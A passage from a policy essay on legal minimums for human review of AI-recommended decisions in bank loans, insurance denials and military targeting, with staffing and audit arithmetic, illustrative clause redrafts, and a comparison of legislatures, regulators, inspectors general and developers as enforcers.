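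A bank that sends its loan officers only refusals can't use the first remedy, because the officers know the system's recommendation as soon as a case arrives. It would have to mix in applications the system approved. An even mix would roughly double the work if the bank did this for every case, but it could use a sample instead. Reviewing 300 refusals and 300 approvals, all unlabelled, would take officers 60 hours at six minutes a case and would show how often they disagreed with the system in each direction.

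### Enough reviewers, with the power to say no

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to tell when they should, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds that the overseer needs protection within the organisation, and calls a review that lacks such conditions "fictional human oversight". Although a rule can't make anyone conscientious, it can require deployers to give reviewers enough time, and forbid them to pay reviewers by the number of refusals they confirm or punish them for overruling the system.

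Time is the easiest of these to check, because it follows from the number of staff:

minutes per case = reviewers × hours each works on reviews × 60 ÷ cases

Suppose that a careful review of one of the bank's refusals takes six minutes on average. The 3,000 refusals then take 300 hours a month, which is two loan officers at 150 hours each. If the bank halves the staff, it halves the time per case:

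| Cases a month | Loan officers | Average time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 4,500 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 600 | 2 | 30 minutes |

Six minutes is only an example, and a regulator should set the real figure by timing careful reviewers. The figure should be an average, because some refusals are obvious and others need half an hour. A deployer could inflate its review times by leaving files open on the screen, but a loan officer who logged six minutes on each of 3,000 cases in a month would be claiming 300 hours of work. A regulator could spot that by comparing the review logs with the payroll.

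If a loan officer costs the bank $50 an hour, the reviews cost $15,000 a month. That is $5 for each refusal, or $1.50 for each of the 10,000 applications. The cost would be small compared with the profit on most loans, but noticeable for a lender that makes very small ones.

A reviewer may also take the blame for decisions they could not control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. A rule that punished both groups equally would make little sense.

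The New York bill risks this mistake because it would let the state fine an individual clinician up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, to a maximum of $100,000 a year. That is fair for a doctor who has time to read the file and doesn't, but much less fair for one whose employer allows a few seconds per case. A better rule would fine the deployer for understaffing and let reviewers decline to sign when they have too little time. The deployer could not refuse an applicant until someone had reviewed the decision, and existing deadlines for answering applicants would stop it from leaving the case open.

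### Exceptions, waivers and changes to the rule

The rule should list every exception, so that the deployer cannot add more. A military list should include missile defence because a ship's crew may have five seconds for each incoming missile. Speed is a weaker argument for exempting planned attacks. US forces reportedly struck roughly 1,000 targets in a day in Iran. Reviewing that many for six minutes each would take 100 hours, or ten officers working ten hours. Even at half an hour per target, the review would take only 50 officers working the same hours, and a force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day could surely find them.

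Unforeseen emergencies will still need waivers. Federal agencies can grant their own under M-25-21, but FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories do not mention any. One of the few in use covers a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy does not even class as high-impact. The low number might mean that agencies comply, or equally that they find it easier to classify a system as not high-impact.

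A stronger rule would let the deployer briefly waive the requirement in a real emergency, but would make it report its reasons to an outside body within days. The waiver would expire unless that body renewed it. This lets the organisation facing the emergency make the initial decision without letting a temporary departure become permanent, as happened when Citigroup left a loosened trading control in place for two years.

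Only the outside body should be able to amend the rule. One objection is that outsiders will write a rigid rule and fail to update it. This is a reasonable concern, because a rule that requires review of every refusal may use the bank's loan officers poorly. In the earlier example, reviewing every refusal fixed 18 more mistakes than it added, while reviewing only the 600 applicants with short credit histories fixed about 50 more than it added. If either review took 300 hours, each net correction would cost about $830 under the first approach and $300 under the second.

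The rule could make review of every refusal the default and let the regulator approve a narrower plan. The bank could use what it knows about its own model to design the plan, but before reducing the number of reviews it would have to show, from a random sample of all its refusals, that the plan left fewer wrong decisions than the default. Approval would last a year, since models and applicants change.

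### How an outsider could check

Under an Alabama law that took effect in October 2026, insurers certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data, does not discriminate and is periodically checked for accuracy, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Washington State's law, in force since June, lets the state insurance commissioner audit insurers' AI, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* explains. Certification costs the state very little, but Knight Capital could probably have certified its disconnected $2 million limit in good faith, so the power to audit is better if the commissioner uses it.

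An auditor does not need to read every file. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the bank's reviewed refusals at random and checks whether the log shows that the loan officer opened the evidence and whether the recorded reason fits it. If 1% of all the reviews failed this test, the chance of picking 300 good ones would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of cases:

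| Cases sampled | Failures found | Failure rate is probably below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

A sample of 300 gives nearly as precise an estimate for 36,000 refusals in a year as for 3,000 in a month, so the size of the bank hardly matters. At 20 minutes a case, a yearly audit would take 100 hours, compared with 3,600 hours for the reviews themselves. The auditor has to draw the sample from the bank's full record of decisions, because the calculation would be invalid if the bank chose the files.

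A clean audit shows that people did the reviews, but it doesn't show whether they reached the right answers. To measure accuracy, the auditor could have independent loan officers decide some of the cases again, or add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already use images of fake weapons to test screeners in this second way. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to distinguish a working review from one done only for show.

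The auditor can also check some reviewers' work more closely. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Constant agreement alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is failing to assess the output, because the system may be good, but it is a sensible reason to sample more of their work.

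A 1% failure rate would be tolerable for loan reviews, but in 1,000 air strikes it would mean ten attacks on targets nobody had properly checked. The military version should therefore require an investigation of every strike that may have killed civilians and of a random sample of the others.

Secrecy makes it hard to publish any of this, but the Pentagon's inspector general could still check it. The inspector general investigates the Department and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Staff with security clearances could read the targeting logs and publish only the numbers of sampled cases, failures and waivers.

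### What the deployer should still decide

A deployer should remain free to choose its reviewers from qualified people, arrange their work, design their screens and add cases that the rule does not cover. It knows which of its products confuse customers and which of its data sources are unreliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining several kinds of oversight depending on the stakes. The bank might review every refusal, have someone check the approvals for odd patterns, and send applications for loans above $100,000 to a senior officer.

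Some deployers may treat the minimum as all they need to do, which could weaken oversight where they already do more. In a British government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, but if they are roughly right, a weak legal minimum could give many organisations a reason to check less.

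The slide-reading rule addresses this by requiring laboratories to set stricter personal limits where necessary. An AI rule could similarly require the deployer to keep its own plan, reasonably designed to catch the errors its system makes, and could let the regulator penalise a poor plan. It should also state that meeting the minimum is no defence to a negligence claim. The deployer would then have a legal reason to do more when it knew its system was failing.

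### Three clauses redrafted

The three drafts below are illustrations, not proposals from any government or company. Each starts from a clause that defers to the deployer.

The military original is OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons, which applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A version with a minimum of its own might read:

> Illustration: The Department may not attack a target that the system has chosen or recommended unless a trained officer with authority to refuse has seen the evidence for that target, including its date, and has approved the attack. A change in Department policy does not alter this rule. The rule does not apply when the system (a) intercepts weapons that are attacking a ship, vehicle or base, while an operator supervises and can stop it; or (b) completes an attack that an officer approved before the radio link failed. The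 secretary may waive the rule for one operation, for up to 30 days, and must send the reasons to the defence committees and the inspector general within seven days. The Department must log every approval and give the logs to the inspector general.

The draft covers software that only recommends targets, which the original largely leaves out. An officer approving the strike on the school in Minab would have had to see how old the record was, though whether that would have prevented the attack depends on facts the Pentagon has not released. The military disadvantage is that a drone patrolling a coast could no longer attack a missile launcher without an officer's approval, so the enemy could protect its launchers by jamming the link. Lawmakers who found this too great a disadvantage could add an exception like the Red Cross's, for purely military objects in an area without civilians.

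An insurer's policy might now say that a clinician reviews denials recommended by AI "where our clinical policy requires it". The redraft borrows from the New York bill and the state laws:

> Illustration: The insurer may not deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary until a clinician qualified in that kind of care has opened the patient's record, considered the treating doctor's recommendation and written a reason specific to the patient. No such review is required for duplicate claims or for services that the plan excludes by name. The insurer may not reward or penalise clinicians based on how many requests they deny. Each month the insurer must report every clinician's denials and hours to the insurance commissioner, who may inspect the logs. Only the commissioner may change or waive this rule.

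Spending six minutes on each of the 300,000 denials that Cigna's doctors allegedly signed in two months would take 30,000 hours, or 100 doctors working full-time over that period. An insurer would probably not hire that many. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review costs $15, and the insurer might decide to pay some of the cheaper claims without a dispute. Patients would gain, although premiums might rise slightly.

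The bank's original promises human approval "wherever our policy requires it". The new version would be:

For example, a rule could forbid a bank to refuse a consumer loan, or offer less than the applicant asked for, until a loan officer has read the application and the evidence behind the system's recommendation, and has recorded a reason for agreeing or disagreeing. The bank would have to employ enough loan officers to allow an average of six minutes a case. The regulator could approve a narrower plan, for up to a year, if a random sample showed that it left fewer wrong decisions. The bank would have to give the regulator its logs, and only the regulator could change or waive the rule.

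The table compares what each pair of clauses allows. Other laws may forbid some of the conduct that the original clauses permit.

| What the deployer does | Original clause | Redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Department drops its policy on human control, then lets the model choose and attack targets | Allowed | Forbidden outside the listed exceptions |
| An officer approves a recommended target without seeing the date of the evidence | Allowed | Forbidden |
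| A doctor signs denials in bulk without opening the files | Allowed if the insurer's policy permits it | Forbidden |
| The insurer pays doctors a bonus for denials | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The bank raises its threshold for human approval from $20,000 to $100,000 | Allowed | Forbidden unless the regulator approves |
| The bank assigns one loan officer to 3,000 refusals | Allowed | Forbidden, as it leaves three minutes a case |

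For the military clause to set an independent minimum of human oversight, Congress would have to require it in every such contract and forbid the parties to weaken it. Otherwise, however the clause was worded, the Department and OpenAI could agree to delete it, and a supplier that refused might lose the contract.

### Who could set the minimum, and who could enforce it

| Body | What it does best | Main weakness |
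| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Fixes the trigger and the standard for every deployer | Slow to update details, and can't check cases itself |
| Regulator | Sets the numbers, approves narrower plans, audits and fines | May lack money or determination |
| Standards body | Describes logs, tests and screens in detail | Its standards are usually voluntary |
| Liability insurer | Demands proof of review before it sells cover | Cares mainly about harm that leads to claims |
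| Inspector general | Reads classified records and reports to Congress | Recommends changes but can't order them |
| Developer | Bans uses by contract, or blocks them in software | Can lose the customer to a competitor |

For the military, the legislature has the strongest claim to set the rule. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that a developer's red lines can't really constrain the government, which can buy from someone else, and that only legislation stays in force after a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must build into them. The military AI bills now before Congress would be a natural place for a rule on human oversight, provided the rule were more specific than requiring "appropriate" oversight.

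Executive rules sometimes outlast the administration that issued them, too. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Trump administration kept much of the Biden administration's approach to risky AI in civilian agencies, including the waiver process. But it did so by choice, and it revoked the earlier ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions.

Procurement rules could come sooner. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) recommends that armed forces write explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, publish what they expect of suppliers, and keep enough in-house expertise to test suppliers' claims. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes disqualifying any product that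 fails the legal criteria and requiring suppliers to accept a new weapons review when an update substantially changes a system. Allenhöfer sees procurement partly as an interim measure until binding rules arrive.

These proposals mostly bind the supplier, while the duty to check a target before attacking falls on the buyer. A procurement rule can ensure that a targeting system displays the date of its evidence and logs each approval, but not that an officer reads the display.

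Developers can go somewhat further through software. A targeting system could block an attack order from reaching a weapon until an identified officer had entered an approval code. This would partly address OpenAI's inability to tell from a request whether anyone has approved the target. It would confirm that an officer had entered the code, but not that the officer had thought about the attack. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, supports built-in limits as a backstop but warns that people will treat them as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them. Castro would therefore put the rules in statute and military doctrine.

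Standards bodies and insurers are better suited to civilian uses. A standards body could specify what a review log must contain, so that a regulator could read every bank's logs the same way, and a legislature could make the standard compulsory. Insurers could charge deployers more if they have too few reviewers, much as they already ask about passwords and backups before insuring a company against hacking. But few refused borrowers sue, so liability insurers have little reason to care about them, and armed forces don't buy liability insurance for air strikes.

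The inspector general would be a good auditor for the Pentagon but not a fully independent one. The defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, although the inspector general must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. If the results had to go straight to the defence committees, Congress would at least notice if the audits stopped.

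Civilian regulators have a different weakness. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO faces a legal threat over claims that it ignored thousands of complaints. New York City's regulator received only two complaints about its hiring law in two years. A regulator with too many complaints or almost none can miss a deployer that isn't reviewing anything. A yearly random sample does not depend on complaints, and a fee on deployers could pay for it. At $100 an hour, the 100-hour audit would cost the bank $10,000 a year, compared with $180,000 for its loan officers' reviews. The regulator should choose the auditor and publish the failure rate, so that outsiders can see which banks failed and whether the regulator acted.
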